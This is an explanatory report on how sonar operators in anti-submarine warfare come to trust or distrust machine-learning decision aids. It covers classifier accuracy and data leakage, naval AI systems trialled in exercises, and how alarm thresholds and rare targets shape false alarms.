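# Operator Trust in Machine-Learning Decision Aids for Sonar in Anti-Submarine Warfare

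## What sonar operators do and what trust in a machine aid means

Anti-submarine warfare is the branch of naval warfare that involves finding, tracking and, in war, attacking submarines. Light and radar do not get far in seawater, but sound can travel through it for hundreds of miles, so the search depends mainly on sonar, the use of underwater sound to detect and locate objects. A sonar operator listens to that sound, studies it on screens and decides whether a faint noise comes from a submarine, a merchant ship, a fishing boat, an animal or nothing in particular. Operators now have decision aids, which are programs that flag sounds or suggest labels for them but leave the decision to the operator. The newer ones use machine learning, meaning they derive their rules from recorded examples. Such an aid is only useful if the operator follows it when it is right and overrules it when it is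 wrong. Psychologists and engineers study this problem under the heading of trust in automation.

### From a sound to a contact

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones, called hydrophones, to pick up the noise that vessels make. Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound, or "ping", and picks up the echoes. The US Navy's *Passive Sonar* fact sheet describes a long array of hydrophones that a surveillance ship tows to detect quiet submarines. Submarines also hunt other submarines, but seldom use active sonar because they need to stay hidden.

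Fay (2023), in *Human-Machine Interfaces for Future Submarine Control Rooms*, divides the sonar operator's work into detection, classification, localisation and tracking. Detection means noticing a sound that stands out from the background. The operator then has a contact, which is anything on sonar that may be a vessel, identified or not. Classification means deciding what kind of thing the contact is. Localisation means working out where it is, and tracking means following it as it moves. Passive sonar gives a sound's direction much more readily than its distance, so other members of the control room team work out range, course and speed from a series of bearings. The steps overlap because an operator usually has several contacts at different stages.

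Aaron Amick, a retired US Navy submarine sonarman, describes classification as a two-step process in TWZ's *How Submarine Sonarmen Tirelessly Hunt For Enemies They Can’t Even See*. The operator hears the contact and forms a first impression of whether it is a merchant ship, trawler, warship, submarine or sea life. The operator then spends 30 to 45 seconds analyzing the contact to establish what engine and pumps are running and what sort of propeller the vessel has. This analysis either confirms the first impression or replaces it.

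Later calculations depend on how the operator classifies the contact. For instance, the team can estimate a contact's speed by measuring how fast its propeller shaft turns and dividing by the number of turns per knot typical of that kind of vessel. Suppose the shaft turns 120 times a minute. If the operator has classified the contact as a ship that needs 10 turns per knot, the estimate is 12 knots. If the ship really needs 8, it is doing 15 knots and may be much closer than the team thinks. Fay points out that the sonar system he analysed does not check the operator's classification, so such a mistake goes straight to the people plotting the contact's position.

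### What the operator hears and sees

Before anything reaches the screen, a computer combines the signals from the many hydrophones in an array and sorts the sound into beams, each covering a range of directions. A sonar may have 20 to 100 beams, according to *A Predictive Task Network Model for Estimating the Effectiveness of Decision Aids* (Matthews, Bos and colleagues, 2006), a study of sonar work in the Canadian Navy.

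New contacts usually show up first on the broadband display, which plots the total sound energy arriving from each bearing. The computer draws this as one horizontal line of marks, and each new line pushes the older ones down the screen, so operators call the picture a waterfall. Background noise leaves scattered specks, while a vessel that keeps making noise leaves a continuous trace. The operator can also move the cursor to a bearing and listen to it, and sometimes hears things the screen does not show. Fay gives the example of clanking chains, which suggest a fishing vessel.

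The operator uses the narrowband display, or LOFARgram (from "low-frequency analysis and recording"), to identify a contact. *Data Processing in Passive Sonar Systems* (Rogoyski and James, 1993) explains how a computer builds one. The computer applies a Fourier transform, which breaks sound into its component frequencies, to a short stretch of digitised sound. It draws the result as a horizontal line, with frequency running from left to right and brightness showing strength, then stacks the line for the next stretch on top. A generator humming steadily at 60 hertz brightens the same spot on each line, and these spots gradually form a vertical line, called a tonal, while random noise does not line up.

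Most machines also produce harmonics, which are tones at multiples of the base frequency, so the same generator may also show at 120 and 180 hertz. Operators have a special cursor for finding lines related in this way. Another display, DEMON (for "demodulated noise"), analyses how the loudness of the broadband noise rises and falls, so the operator can read off the number of propeller shafts and blades.

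Matthews and colleagues explain that classes of ship mostly do not have patterns that an operator can recognise at a glance. One large vessel may produce between 25 and 100 lines. The number varies with distance and with the machinery that is running, and ocean conditions can shift the apparent frequencies and change the relative strength of the harmonics. When several vessels are in range, their patterns overlap. The operator therefore has to work through the lines one by one.

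For much of a watch there is also nothing of interest to find. Amick describes a search cycle that operators repeat for up to six hours at a time. Mackie (1967), in *Human Factor Problems in Anti-Submarine Warfare*, summed up nine years of research for the US Navy and described the job as often boring and monotonous, with rare targets and almost no feedback on performance. An operator who dismisses a faint contact may never find out what it was. Mackie's group also showed operators films of active-sonar echoes recorded at sea, and found that the operators differed in what they took to be a target. Operators mostly did not report contacts that failed this first screening.

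### Forty-four beams and 2,500 unwanted lines

Matthews and colleagues estimated the workload with a task network model, which they built with advice from an experienced navy sonar trainer. This is a computer simulation that links the operator's individual tasks and gives each one a typical duration, a chance of success and a load on attention. The model had 44 beams and two operators. One searched for contacts, marking every line as known, possible or unknown and logging it before moving to the next beam. The other started by cleaning up the display.

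Operators have to do the clean-up because their ship normally travels with friendly ships, whose machinery fills the screens with lines. The model had five such ships, each audible on five beams, so there were 625 lines to find and set aside at 25 lines per ship on each beam, and 2,500 at 100 lines. The lines move to other beams as the ships change position, and the work has to start again. At sea a single clean-up can take hours and occupy one operator almost constantly. The work is not difficult. Matthews and colleagues report that people often call it "brain dead" and that boredom leads to mistakes in the log. Other contacts can appear during the clean-up. In the model each lasted between 200 and 600 seconds, and if neither operator got to it in time, they missed or misclassified it.

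Rogoyski and James had made a more general case for automation on similar grounds. They thought human operators were better than the automatic systems of 1993 at telling vessels from noise. But a person cannot look at everything, so they argued that a machine will do better overall once the volume of data is large enough, however good the operator is.

The aid that Matthews and colleagues modelled was meant to help with the clean-up. Software would use the recorded signature of each friendly ship, its position and speed, and the state of the ocean to predict which lines should appear on which beam. It would then lay the predicted pattern over the display as a template, brightening any real lines underneath. The operator would judge whether the signature was there and, if so, confirm it with a quick entry instead of a handwritten log. If the pattern did not fit, the operator would analyse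 the lines in the old way and correct the database.

The team ran the model ten times for each condition, with each run covering 8.3 hours. The averages were as follows.

| Lines from friendly ships | Clean-ups without aid | Clean-ups with aid | Contacts identified without aid | Contacts identified with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 625 | 4 | 17.2 | 37.3 | 50.9 |
| 2,500 | 1 | 8 | 33.8 | 40.9 |

Contacts rose by 36.5% under the lighter load and 21% under the heavier because the second operator had time to join the search. The eightfold gain in clean-ups under the heavier load is less reliable than it looks, because the model counted only completed clean-ups and the unaided operator was partway through a second one when the run ended.

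The team had also estimated, partly from published data on similar tasks, how quickly people would work with the template. They could not get enough trained sonar operators to check this estimate. *Modeling the Effectiveness of Tools to Assist Sonar Operators*, a companion paper by Matthews, Bos and colleagues, describes how they instead trained 20 volunteers from outside the navy on a simplified version of the task. Each volunteer then worked through two two-hour sessions, either with templates or without. Every screen held 125 lines, made up of one to three ship signatures of 25 lines each and noise lines that looked the same. Each additional ship on a beam took 126 seconds to identify without the template and 17.6 seconds with it. The template raised the rate of clean-ups by a factor of 4.6, compared with 4.3 in the model. The experiment did not include the heavier load, but extrapolation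 gave a factor of 7.4, compared with 8 in the model.

This is decent evidence that a template saves time, at least for newly trained people on a simplified task, but it shows very little about trust. The volunteers picked the templates themselves from a set, so they never had to decide whether to believe a prediction made by the software. The published results also cover speed and workload, but not how often anyone accepted a wrong match.

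Those questions become pressing once software also does the detecting and labelling. In *Lessons Learned from Application of Software Agent and Decision Support Technologies*, a Canadian defence presentation, McFadden describes the operator's job changing from searching the incoming data to monitoring the output of a system that has already searched it. The operator removes the false alarms and passes on the rest. McFadden worried that operators would concentrate on what the system had found and overlook what it had missed. Amick's account suggests that US submarines already work partly this way, with algorithms that flag possible targets for operators to verify.

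### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the most widely used definition of trust in a machine, which is the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals in a situation marked by uncertainty and vulnerability. For a sonar operator, trust is the belief that the aid will help with a contact that nobody can yet identify for certain. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Reliance is what the operator does with the aid's advice. An operator expresses trust by saying that the classifier is good with merchant ships, and relies on it by logging a contact as a merchant ship because the classifier gave it that label.

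Lee and See note that reliance is often a matter of degree. An operator might accept a label outright, accept it after a quick listen, or use the aid's flags only to choose which beam to look at first.

Calibrated trust rises and falls with the aid's reliability, the share of cases it gets right, in the current conditions. If an aid labels contacts well in deep, quiet water but badly near a busy coast, an operator with calibrated trust believes it more readily in deep, quiet water. Not everyone uses this standard. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi, Vereschak and colleagues found that the field has no single definition of appropriate trust.

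Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, as when the aid labels a submarine as a trawler and the operator moves on to the next beam. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, as when the aid flags a faint tonal from a real submarine and the operator dismisses it as noise. Lee and See call these failures misuse and disuse, which they define a little more broadly. A single case of either proves little, because someone who follows an aid that is right 95 times in 100 will accept some of the five wrong labels and may still be using it sensibly. Experimenters therefore count acceptances and rejections over many trials.

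### Why a distrustful operator may still follow the aid

People rely on what they trust, up to a point. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance particularly when a system is too complicated, or a situation too unexpected, for anyone to understand the automation completely. An operator using a machine-learning classifier is in roughly that position. But workload also affects reliance, and its effect can oppose that of trust.

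The clearest evidence comes from two experiments by McFadden, Giesbrecht and Gula (1998), in *Use of an automatic tracker as a function of its reliability*. Their participants followed several moving targets on a simulated display. At regular intervals a new batch of signals arrived, some from the targets and some spurious, and the participant had to match signals to targets by hand or else assign targets to an automatic tracker. In the first experiment people used the tracker more when it was more reliable, but their use also depended on how well they could do the job themselves. In the second, the experimenters varied the number of targets. When there were many, most participants kept handing targets to the tracker whether its reliability was high or only moderate. (In McFadden's later summary of this line of work, a moderately reliable tracker was one that kept hold of 70 to 80% of its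 targets.)

The experiment used a tracking game with no listening and varied the tracker's reliability, so any conclusion about trust is an inference, though it seems a fair one. A person who has watched the tracker lose a quarter of its targets has good reason to distrust it, but may still hand over the next target because they would otherwise lose even more. The tracker's mistakes also did fairly little harm in this task, since participants could take a target back whenever they noticed an error. An operator with 44 beams to search and a mediocre classifier may well reason the same way.

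A skilled sonar operator could also think highly of an aid and still prefer to do the classifying personally. McFadden reports that when there were only a few targets, people who tracked well by hand tended to use the tracker less, even when it was reliable. She also notes that users may be reluctant to use automation when they will be held responsible for its decisions. Researchers therefore cannot infer trust from heavy use of an aid, or assume that operators who report trusting it on a questionnaire will follow it on a busy watch.

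### Where the evidence comes from

There is little public evidence on sonar operators, partly because they are few and hard to reach, and partly because of secrecy. Many of the technical reports behind Mackie's summary were confidential when he wrote it. The best evidence would come from trained operators using a real classifier on sounds recorded at sea, because only they have the skill and habits that the aid has to fit. Interviews and task analyses with sonar experts, such as the trainer who advised Matthews and colleagues, are the next best source. They are good evidence of what the work involves, but much weaker evidence of how operators would treat an aid they have never used. Mine-hunting studies can use real sonar images and sometimes experienced operators, but looking for a still object on the seabed is a different job from recognising a moving vessel by its noise. Experiments in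 which novices view sonar images or simulated displays are less useful than these sources. *Performance during a Task That Simulates Passive Sonar Operator Duties*, for example, reports novices' accuracy, confidence and response times as the strength and number of the signals changed. Such experiments can isolate a cause, but they cannot show when someone with years of listening experience would overrule a machine. Simulated maritime tasks with students or members of the public are even less like sonar operators' work. Michailovs (2019), in *Increased Information Integration in Future Undersea Command and Control*, describes a nine-hour experiment with 16 teams of five novices in a simulated submarine control room, which suits questions about workload and teamwork better than questions about judging sounds. General automation experiments like the tracking game can reveal a tendency, such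 as relying on a poor tracker when busy, but researchers still have to check whether sonar operators share it.

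## How a machine classifier labels a contact and how often it is right

To trust an aid to the right degree, an operator needs to know roughly how reliable it is. The usual starting point is the developers' accuracy figure, the percentage of test recordings that the classifier labelled correctly. This figure depends heavily on how the developers chose the recordings. In one case described below, the same kind of network scored 89% on one selection and 42% on another.

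### From recorded sound to label

Navies keep the details of their classifiers secret, but published research shows how one can work. *UniqueShip* (Hashemi, Stout and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a classifier that sorts ships by their noise. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the US military, paid for the work.

The recordings came from two hydrophones about 100 metres down in the Strait of Georgia, on Canada's Pacific coast. The team cut the sound into five-second clips and labelled them using the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio system ships use to broadcast their identity, type and position. If one ship was within two kilometres of the hydrophone and no other was within four, the team labelled the clips with that ship's type. If there was no ship within eight kilometres, they labelled the clips as background.

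The computer then turns each clip into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment. It uses a Fourier transform, as for the LOFARgram on an operator's screen, but the team's basic version analyzes only about a fortieth of a second of sound at a time, which blurs the frequencies. The picture's rows are about 39 hertz apart, so a generator's tones at 60 and 120 hertz are within a row or two of each other. The team also tried a Mel spectrogram, which gives more of the picture to low frequencies, roughly matching human hearing. It worked better than the basic version with every network they tested.

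The picture goes into a neural network, a program whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Hashemi and colleagues started with networks that other researchers had trained on ordinary photographs and added a final part that produces a score for each class. During training, the software compares these scores with the correct label for each clip and adjusts the weights slightly to raise the correct class's score. The team went through the training clips 30 times.

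The raw scores can be any size, so networks of this kind usually convert them into shares that add up to 1. The standard formula, called softmax, is

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n)),

where z_k is the raw score for class k and n is the number of classes. Suppose a clip gets raw scores of 2 for cargo ship, 1.5 for tanker, 0 for tug, −0.5 for passenger ship and −2 for background. The shares come to about 54%, 33%, 7%, 4% and 1%, so the label on the screen is "cargo ship". If the display leaves out the scores, the operator cannot tell that tanker was a fairly close second. (Even with the scores on show, 54% does not have to mean that such labels are right 54% of the time.)

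Because the shares have to add up to 1, one class always has the largest. A network trained on these five classes would label the sound of a submarine as a cargo ship, a tug or even background, unless its designers had added a way to reject sounds that fit none of them.

### Aids that point to a beam

Some aids avoid this problem by not naming contacts. Rice and Lowe, in *A Decision Support System to Ease Operator Overload in Multibeam Passive Sonar*, describe one that shows which beams contain something unusual and leaves the rest to the operator.

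The aid first predicts each sample of sound in a beam from the samples just before it. The prediction errors are called residuals, and the aid describes their pattern with a mixture of five statistical distributions, including some suited to rain and to clutter. It then compares the beams, giving equal weight to differences in frequency and in residuals. It draws each beam as a dot on a flat map, with similar beams close together. Shading shows where dots normally fall, based on earlier sound from the same array, and a bigger dot means the beam is less like that earlier sound.

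Rice and Lowe tried this on 100 seconds of sound recorded by an array of 32 hydrophones in Portland Bay in the UK and combined into 33 beams. A speedboat and another ship were in the area. One second into the recording, only five of the 33 beams stood out enough to need checking. They then added an artificial signal with tones at 151 and 163 hertz, at about a twentieth of the power of the background, and moved it steadily from the first beam to the last. They adjusted the total energy in each beam so that the signal would not show on a broadband display. The signal was also invisible on a LOFARgram, but the aid highlighted it as it crossed the array. In a further trial, the aid picked out four quiet signals at once.

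This is impressive for such faint signals, but the recording was short, the weather was fine and no operators took part. The claim that the aid reduces workload is based on the number of beams left to check. Rice and Lowe let the operator decide how unusual a beam must be to justify an alarm, and argue that this avoids the high false alarm rates of automatic detectors. It may instead leave the operator to deal with the false alarms, since an unusual beam may contain only an unfamiliar fishing boat. Rice and Lowe list as future work a version that would highlight submarines but not merchant ships.

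When an aid only flags beams for attention, a busy operator may never get to a beam it wrongly fails to flag. A false flag takes up some of the operator's time, but the operator still judges the sound without a suggested answer. An aid that names the contact gives an answer before the operator has worked one out, and if that answer is wrong, the operator has to notice and overrule it.

### When the test contains the same ships as the training

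Developers test a classifier on recordings they kept out of its training. They often pick these at random, and with ship noise this causes a problem called data leakage. A ship that spends ten minutes near a hydrophone yields 120 similar five-second clips, and a random split puts some in the training data and some in the test. The network can then label the test clips correctly by matching them to that particular ship, even if it has learned little about how tankers or tugs sound in general.

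The remedy is to keep all of a ship's clips on the same side of the split between training and test data. Hashemi and colleagues grouped clips by the identity number in each ship's AIS signal, and grouped background clips by day for the same reason. They trained networks with and without leakage on their own collection, UniqueShip, and two older public ones, DeepShip and VTUAD. The table shows the average accuracy over five splits of the data for the network that did best on UniqueShip without leakage.

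| Collection | Ships | Same ships in training and test | Different ships in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepShip | 265 | 71% | 59% |
| VTUAD | 93 | 89% | 42% |
| UniqueShip | 3,175 | 83% | 67% |

Leakage raised accuracy by 10 to 48 percentage points on the two older collections, across both kinds of spectrogram. It raised accuracy by 8 to 21 points on UniqueShip, depending on the network and the spectrogram.

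Two things probably make the gap so large for VTUAD. Its clips last one second, so neighbouring seconds of one recording can end up in both the training and test sets. The version in this experiment also has only five tankers and nine passenger ships. Once the testers set aside a tanker or two, the network has very few left to learn from, so the shortage of ships probably explains some of the drop to 42%.

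An operator told that the aid was 89% accurate would expect 11 wrong labels in every 100. With unfamiliar ships like those in the stricter VTUAD test, 58 would be wrong. Believing the test report would therefore lead the operator to rely on the aid far too much.

A leaky test still measures how well the classifier recognises ships it already has on record, which navies also care about. According to El Español's *China confecciona una base de datos acústica para que sus submarinos identifiquen* (2026), the Chinese navy has set up a database of ship sounds for its submarine crews to compare with what they pick up. The Chinese government says that sonar operators in a recent exercise used it to find a ship again after it had changed course and speed to evade them. China has not said whether the database includes particular US ships. A classifier built on such a library might be very good with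 vessels in the library and poor with all others. Its operators would need an accuracy figure for each group and a way to tell which figure applied to a given contact.

### Which ships the classifier gets wrong

The 67% for UniqueShip includes background clips, which were fairly easy to identify because background is mostly the absence of a ship. When Hashemi and colleagues left these out, the network labelled about 62% of clips correctly. It confused cargo ships and tankers more than any other pair, and did worst on tankers. Confusing the two may not matter to an operator who only wants to rule out a submarine, but it does matter if the control room team then estimates the contact's speed from its class.

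The average also depends on the proportion of each class in the test. The team tested the network on equal amounts of sound from all five classes, but the full collection has about 1,140 hours of tugs and less than 47 hours of tankers. The same network would probably score differently on a normal day's traffic.

Errors also cluster by ship. Hashemi and colleagues trained a second program to predict whether the classifier had labelled a clip correctly, using facts about the ship but not the sound. Guessing "correct" every time would be right for 61.7% of clips. Given the ship's identity, the second program was right for about 77%. It did equally well when given length, speed and other details instead of the identity, even for ships it had not been trained on. Distance from the hydrophone was almost no help by itself, at least within the two-kilometre limit.

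When the aid labels a contact "tug" six times in 30 seconds, the operator does not have six independent pieces of evidence. If the first label is wrong, whatever caused the error is probably still present in the sixth clip.

### More ships help more than more hours

Hashemi and colleagues tested whether a classifier improves more when it is trained on more ships or on more hours of sound. In one experiment, they held the amount of sound at five hours per class and varied the number of ships. Each doubling of the number of ships raised accuracy by 2.4 to 2.6 points. In the other, they kept all 3,175 ships and varied the amount of sound, up to about 42 hours per class. Each doubling of the hours raised accuracy by only 0.8 to 1.3 points. Doubling the ships therefore helped two to three times as much as doubling the hours. Even so, at 2.5 points per doubling, a gain of ten points would take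 16 times as many ships.

A navy can record its own submarines as often as it likes, but foreign ones are few and try not to be heard. Vaccaro (2021), of the US Office of Naval Research, wrote in *Emerging Undersea Signal Processing Challenges for Future Navy Systems* that some of the most important sonar data are modest in quantity and cover few environments, and that recordings of the most important targets are the rarest. A network trained on so few examples easily fits their peculiarities and the noise around them. Vaccaro added that developers train classifiers on a mixture of environments to make them robust, which generally keeps them from performing their best in any one environment. An operator who knows only the aid's overall accuracy therefore does not know how accurate it will be in the current conditions.

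Public collections cannot supply the missing submarine recordings, because their labels come from AIS and a submerged submarine does not broadcast its position. The ships in the tests above were cargo ships, tankers, tugs and passenger ships, all recorded in one stretch of water and no more than four kilometres from the hydrophone. UniqueShip also leaves out any sound recorded while two or more ships were close by. By contrast, Defense News' *France turns to AI for signals analysis in underwater acoustics war* (2024) quotes Vincent Magnan, head of the French Navy's acoustic analysis centre, who said that by 2020 a sonar operator could be following a hundred contacts at ranges of over 200 kilometres. The UniqueShip results are good evidence that careless testing inflates accuracy, but they don't show how often a naval classifier recognises a submarine. The recordings and test results that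 would show this are secret.

### SensorMAX and other naval systems

Navies and manufacturers mostly publish information about speed and workload. A recent example is Lockheed Martin's (2026) account of its product SensorMAX, which the US Navy tried in July 2026 at RIMPAC, a multinational exercise off Hawaii. The company says two MH-60R helicopters used it on a series of anti-submarine missions. The helicopters dropped sonobuoys, floating devices that pick up underwater sound and radio it back. SensorMAX monitored the sound and helped the crew identify targets. The company says a crew could manage eight sonobuoys at once, twice as many as with older equipment.

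Lockheed Martin also says that operators can retrain the classifier in under five minutes. When a new sound turned up during the exercise, operators on the ground labelled it, retrained the classifier and sent a small update to the helicopter over an encrypted link. Such updates are useful because, as Military Aerospace's *Lockheed demonstrates AI-enabled sonar classifier updates during RIMPAC* notes, acoustic signatures vary with the ocean, the vessel and the sensor, so a classifier that worked last month may do worse today.

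But five minutes leaves little time to check the new version, or to notice that someone mislabelled the new sound. A crew used to the old version's mistakes might also have to learn the new version's. And if the ground team checked the update on more sound from the same vessel, the leakage that Hashemi and colleagues describe would affect the result.

In August, Fabey's *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise* quoted Richard Whitfield, a Lockheed Martin engineer, on a trial of SensorMAX against a standard training target before RIMPAC. Whitfield said the company had expected the system to shorten the initial detection phase by about five minutes, but it shortened it by seven and a half. He considers SensorMAX ready for real operations, while US Navy officials were not discussing their immediate plans. The saving is hard to judge without knowing how long detection normally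 took or how many harmless sounds the system flagged.

Australia, Britain and the United States have jointly developed classifiers under their AUKUS defence partnership. Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, announced that US maritime patrol aircraft had processed data with British algorithms for the first time. The Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025) reports the first flight of the jointly developed algorithms on an Australian P-8A Poseidon, a submarine-hunting patrol aircraft. Wing Commander Kate Conroy, who is responsible for the ethical use of AI in an Australian air force innovation unit, called the AI "a helper, not a decider". According to the department's *Capability achievements*, the algorithms analyse data from all three countries' sonobuoys and let the forces locate and identify submarines more quickly than human operators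 could alone. This claim covers speed but not accuracy. Britain has not yet flown the algorithms on its own P-8s but plans to, according to a minister's answer to Parliament (Pollard, *Boeing P-8*, 2026).

The defence company Helsing describes its classifier, Lura, as a large acoustic model, by analogy with large language models, and claims it has unprecedented sensitivity. Naval News' *Helsing completes at-sea trials of integrated Fathom / Lura UUV capability* reports that developers trained Lura on catalogues of past underwater recordings and tried it at sea with Fathom, a two-metre underwater glider that carries an acoustic sensor. In *Unmanned Marine Systems*, Pollard (2025) told Parliament that Helsing had given the Royal Navy a demonstration that December. Chinese researchers are working on similar aids. Peck, in Military Times, mentions Chinese media reports of an AI system that combines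 sonobuoy data with measurements of water temperature and salinity.

The French Navy has given the clearest account of how an aid changes the work, although it concerns analysts ashore. According to Defense News, Magnan said that two expert listeners needed more than 40 working days to go through 12 days of sound recorded off Toulon. Software from the French company Preligens extracted the useful signals in four to five hours, and human analysis then took another five to six days. The software could also tell hobby boats from commercial vessels and count propeller blades. In May 2024 the navy planned to test it on submarines by the end of that year and deploy it in 2025. Analysts save most of the time by not listening to the sound the software filters out. To know how far to trust the filter, they would have to listen to some of the discarded sound and count the signals it had missed.

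## Alarm thresholds, false alarms and the rarity of submarines

An aid that flags contacts can mistakenly flag something harmless or fail to flag a submarine. Developers can make one mistake rarer and the other more common by moving the alert threshold, sometimes without changing the aid's overall accuracy. The threshold affects how operators treat the aid, because people react differently to the two mistakes. Since submarines are rare, even a good aid will mostly flag other things.

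### Hits, misses and the threshold

Engineers and psychologists analyse these mistakes with signal detection theory, which sorts decisions into four outcomes. When a target is present, an alert is a hit and silence is a miss. When there is no target, an alert is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. The hit rate, H, is the share of targets that the aid flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of non-targets that it flags. This rate differs from the share of alerts that are false.

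Most aids score each contact and alert the operator if the score passes a threshold. In a simple sonar detector, the score is the strength of the signal relative to the background noise. DOSITS's *Detection Threshold for Sonar*, a page on an educational website about underwater sound, explains that a high threshold admits only strong signals, so it produces few false alarms but many misses. A low threshold admits weaker targets, but also peaks in the noise. Plotting the hit rate (H) against the false-alarm rate (F) for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

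Two numbers describe an aid's position on such a plot:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the aid distinguishes targets from non-targets, and is 0 if it flags both equally often. Response bias, c, is positive for an aid that seldom gives alerts and negative for one that gives them readily. The formulas assume that the scores of targets and non-targets follow bell curves of equal width, which is only roughly true of real aids.

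The settings in the table come from a simulated aid in a mine-hunting experiment, reported in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021). Half of the sonar images contained a mine.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mines flagged (H) | 78% | 90% |
| Mine-free images flagged (F) | 12% | 24% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.95 | 1.99 |
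| Response bias (c) | 0.20 | −0.29 |
| Images labelled correctly | 83% | 83% |

The two aids score the same on the usual measure of accuracy, but one misses more than twice as many mines and the other raises twice as many false alarms.

### Why designers set the threshold low

A designer who knew how much harm each kind of mistake does could calculate where to set the threshold. Suppose that, given the evidence, a contact has probability p of being a submarine. Ignoring it has an expected harm of p times the harm of a miss, and flagging it has an expected harm of (1 − p) times the harm of a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, flagging is the better choice whenever p is above 1/101, or about 1%. By this reasoning, an alert can be worth giving even if it is almost certainly false.

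Nobody can reliably value a lost ship, so sonar designers usually set a tolerable false-alarm probability and maximize detections within it, according to DOSITS. This rule, known as the Neyman-Pearson criterion, is convenient because it does not require them to know how common targets are. For the same reason, it does not limit the number of false alarms an operator will face for each real submarine.

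In most safety-related work, designers strongly favour avoiding misses. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach and attributes the large number of false alarms in such workplaces to it. The settings of naval aids are secret, though Knocton and colleagues say that mine-detection aids typically have low thresholds. In *Binary classification of mine-like-objects within side scan sonar images*, Chacko and Grabert (2024) found that their neural network raised more false alarms than an experienced operator looking at sonar images. A low threshold could explain this, but so could poor sensitivity, and their summary gives no hit rates.

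Operators also have a threshold for reporting a contact. Wylie and Mackie (1972), in *Active Sonar Target Detection and Reporting*, surveyed 119 sonar operators and 99 officers from 20 US destroyers. Each ranked 17 situations, from routine night steaming to protecting a wartime convoy, by how certain they would need to be before reporting a contact. They then ranked the situations by the harm from a missed contact, a false one or a delay, and by the likelihood of meeting a submarine. They would report on the weakest evidence in wartime, when misses and delays would do the most harm. The likelihood of a submarine and the harm from false contacts had less influence on how certain they would need to be.

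The respondents agreed closely about everything except false contacts. About 55% thought false contacts would do the most harm in war, 28% thought they would do the least harm in war, and the answers of the other 17% followed no pattern. Both views are defensible. Saving a ship is worth a wasted report, but escorts that leave their positions to chase a false contact can open a gap for a real submarine.

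The survey dates from long before machine-learning aids and records what people said they would do with active sonar. Wylie and Mackie concluded that operators in peacetime set a strict threshold for reporting, which spared the rest of the ship many false contacts but also screened out real ones. This still suggests a difficulty for designers, because even when an aid flags everything suspicious, a strict operator can decide not to report a real contact.

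### What happened when the threshold moved

Knocton and colleagues tested how people respond to a change in alarm threshold. Their 70 participants were students with an average age of 20, not sonar operators. Each looked at sonar images of the seabed, half of which had an artificial mine blended in, and clicked on the mine or on a "no mine" button. When the aid was on, it drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine.

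After some practice with feedback, each participant did two blocks of 50 images without the aid and two blocks of 100 with it, one at each threshold. None of these blocks had feedback. Everyone knew that the aid was imperfect and that its false-alarm rate could change. Before each aided block, the researchers told half of the participants whether the rate was high (24%) or low (12%), and that the aid might find more mines at the high rate and fewer at the low one. They described these figures as shares of all trials when they were shares of the mine-free ones, so anyone who took the wording literally expected twice as many false alarms as there were.

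Even so, the informed participants trusted the aid more. The difference was modest and only just statistically significant. The false-alarm rate itself had no detectable effect on trust in either group.

When the aid flagged more images, the uninformed participants became readier to say "mine" themselves, and their average response bias fell from 1.12 to 1.01. The informed group's bias fell only from 1.12 to 1.09. Mines were equally common in both blocks, so the aid seems to have influenced the uninformed participants' responses. Knowing the rate kept participants' bias steadier, but it did not make them significantly better at telling mines from other objects.

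The aid did not help participants much. They got 70% of images right in their first unaided block and 84% in their second. With the aid, they got 81% right when its false-alarm rate was low and 82% when it was high, while the aid alone would have scored 83%. At the high rate, their sensitivity and their confidence in their own ability were significantly lower than in the second unaided block. Participants were still learning during the session, which complicates the comparison, but there is no sign that they benefited from an aid about as accurate as they were.

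Knocton and colleagues point out that experienced operators would be quicker to spot the aid's mistakes. The study also differs from work at sea because half of its images contained a mine. The same aid gives very different results if targets are much rarer.

### If one contact in a hundred is a submarine

An operator who gets an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, or PPV. It depends on the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate, π, which is the share of all contacts that are targets:

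PPV = πH / [πH + (1 − π)F]

When half the cases contain targets, alerts from Knocton's aid are correct 87% of the time at the higher threshold and 79% at the lower. Suppose an aid with the same error rates is searching for submarines, and one contact in 100 is a submarine. The 1% is only an illustration, because the real share is not public and varies from place to place. Out of 10,000 contacts, 100 are submarines, and the results are as follows.

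| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines flagged | 78 | 90 |
| Submarines missed | 22 | 10 |
| False alarms | 1,188 | 2,376 |
| Alerts that are right (PPV) | 6% | 4% |
| Unflagged contacts that are harmless | 99.7% | 99.9% |

The aid tells submarines from harmless contacts as well as it did before. But there are 99 harmless contacts for every submarine, so false alarms on 12% of the harmless contacts far outnumber correct alarms on 78% of the submarines. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), a mathematical study of systems that screen large populations for a few targets, calls this the base-rate trap.

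Lowering the threshold also adds more false alarms per additional detection when targets are rare. In the mine experiment, it added one false alarm for each additional mine the aid flagged. In the submarine example, it finds 12 more submarines but adds 1,188 false alarms, or 99 for each additional submarine. If an operator spends 30 to 45 seconds analysing each flagged contact, as Amick describes, the 1,200 additional alerts take 10 to 15 hours to check. The lower threshold may still be worthwhile in wartime, provided someone has time to check the alerts.

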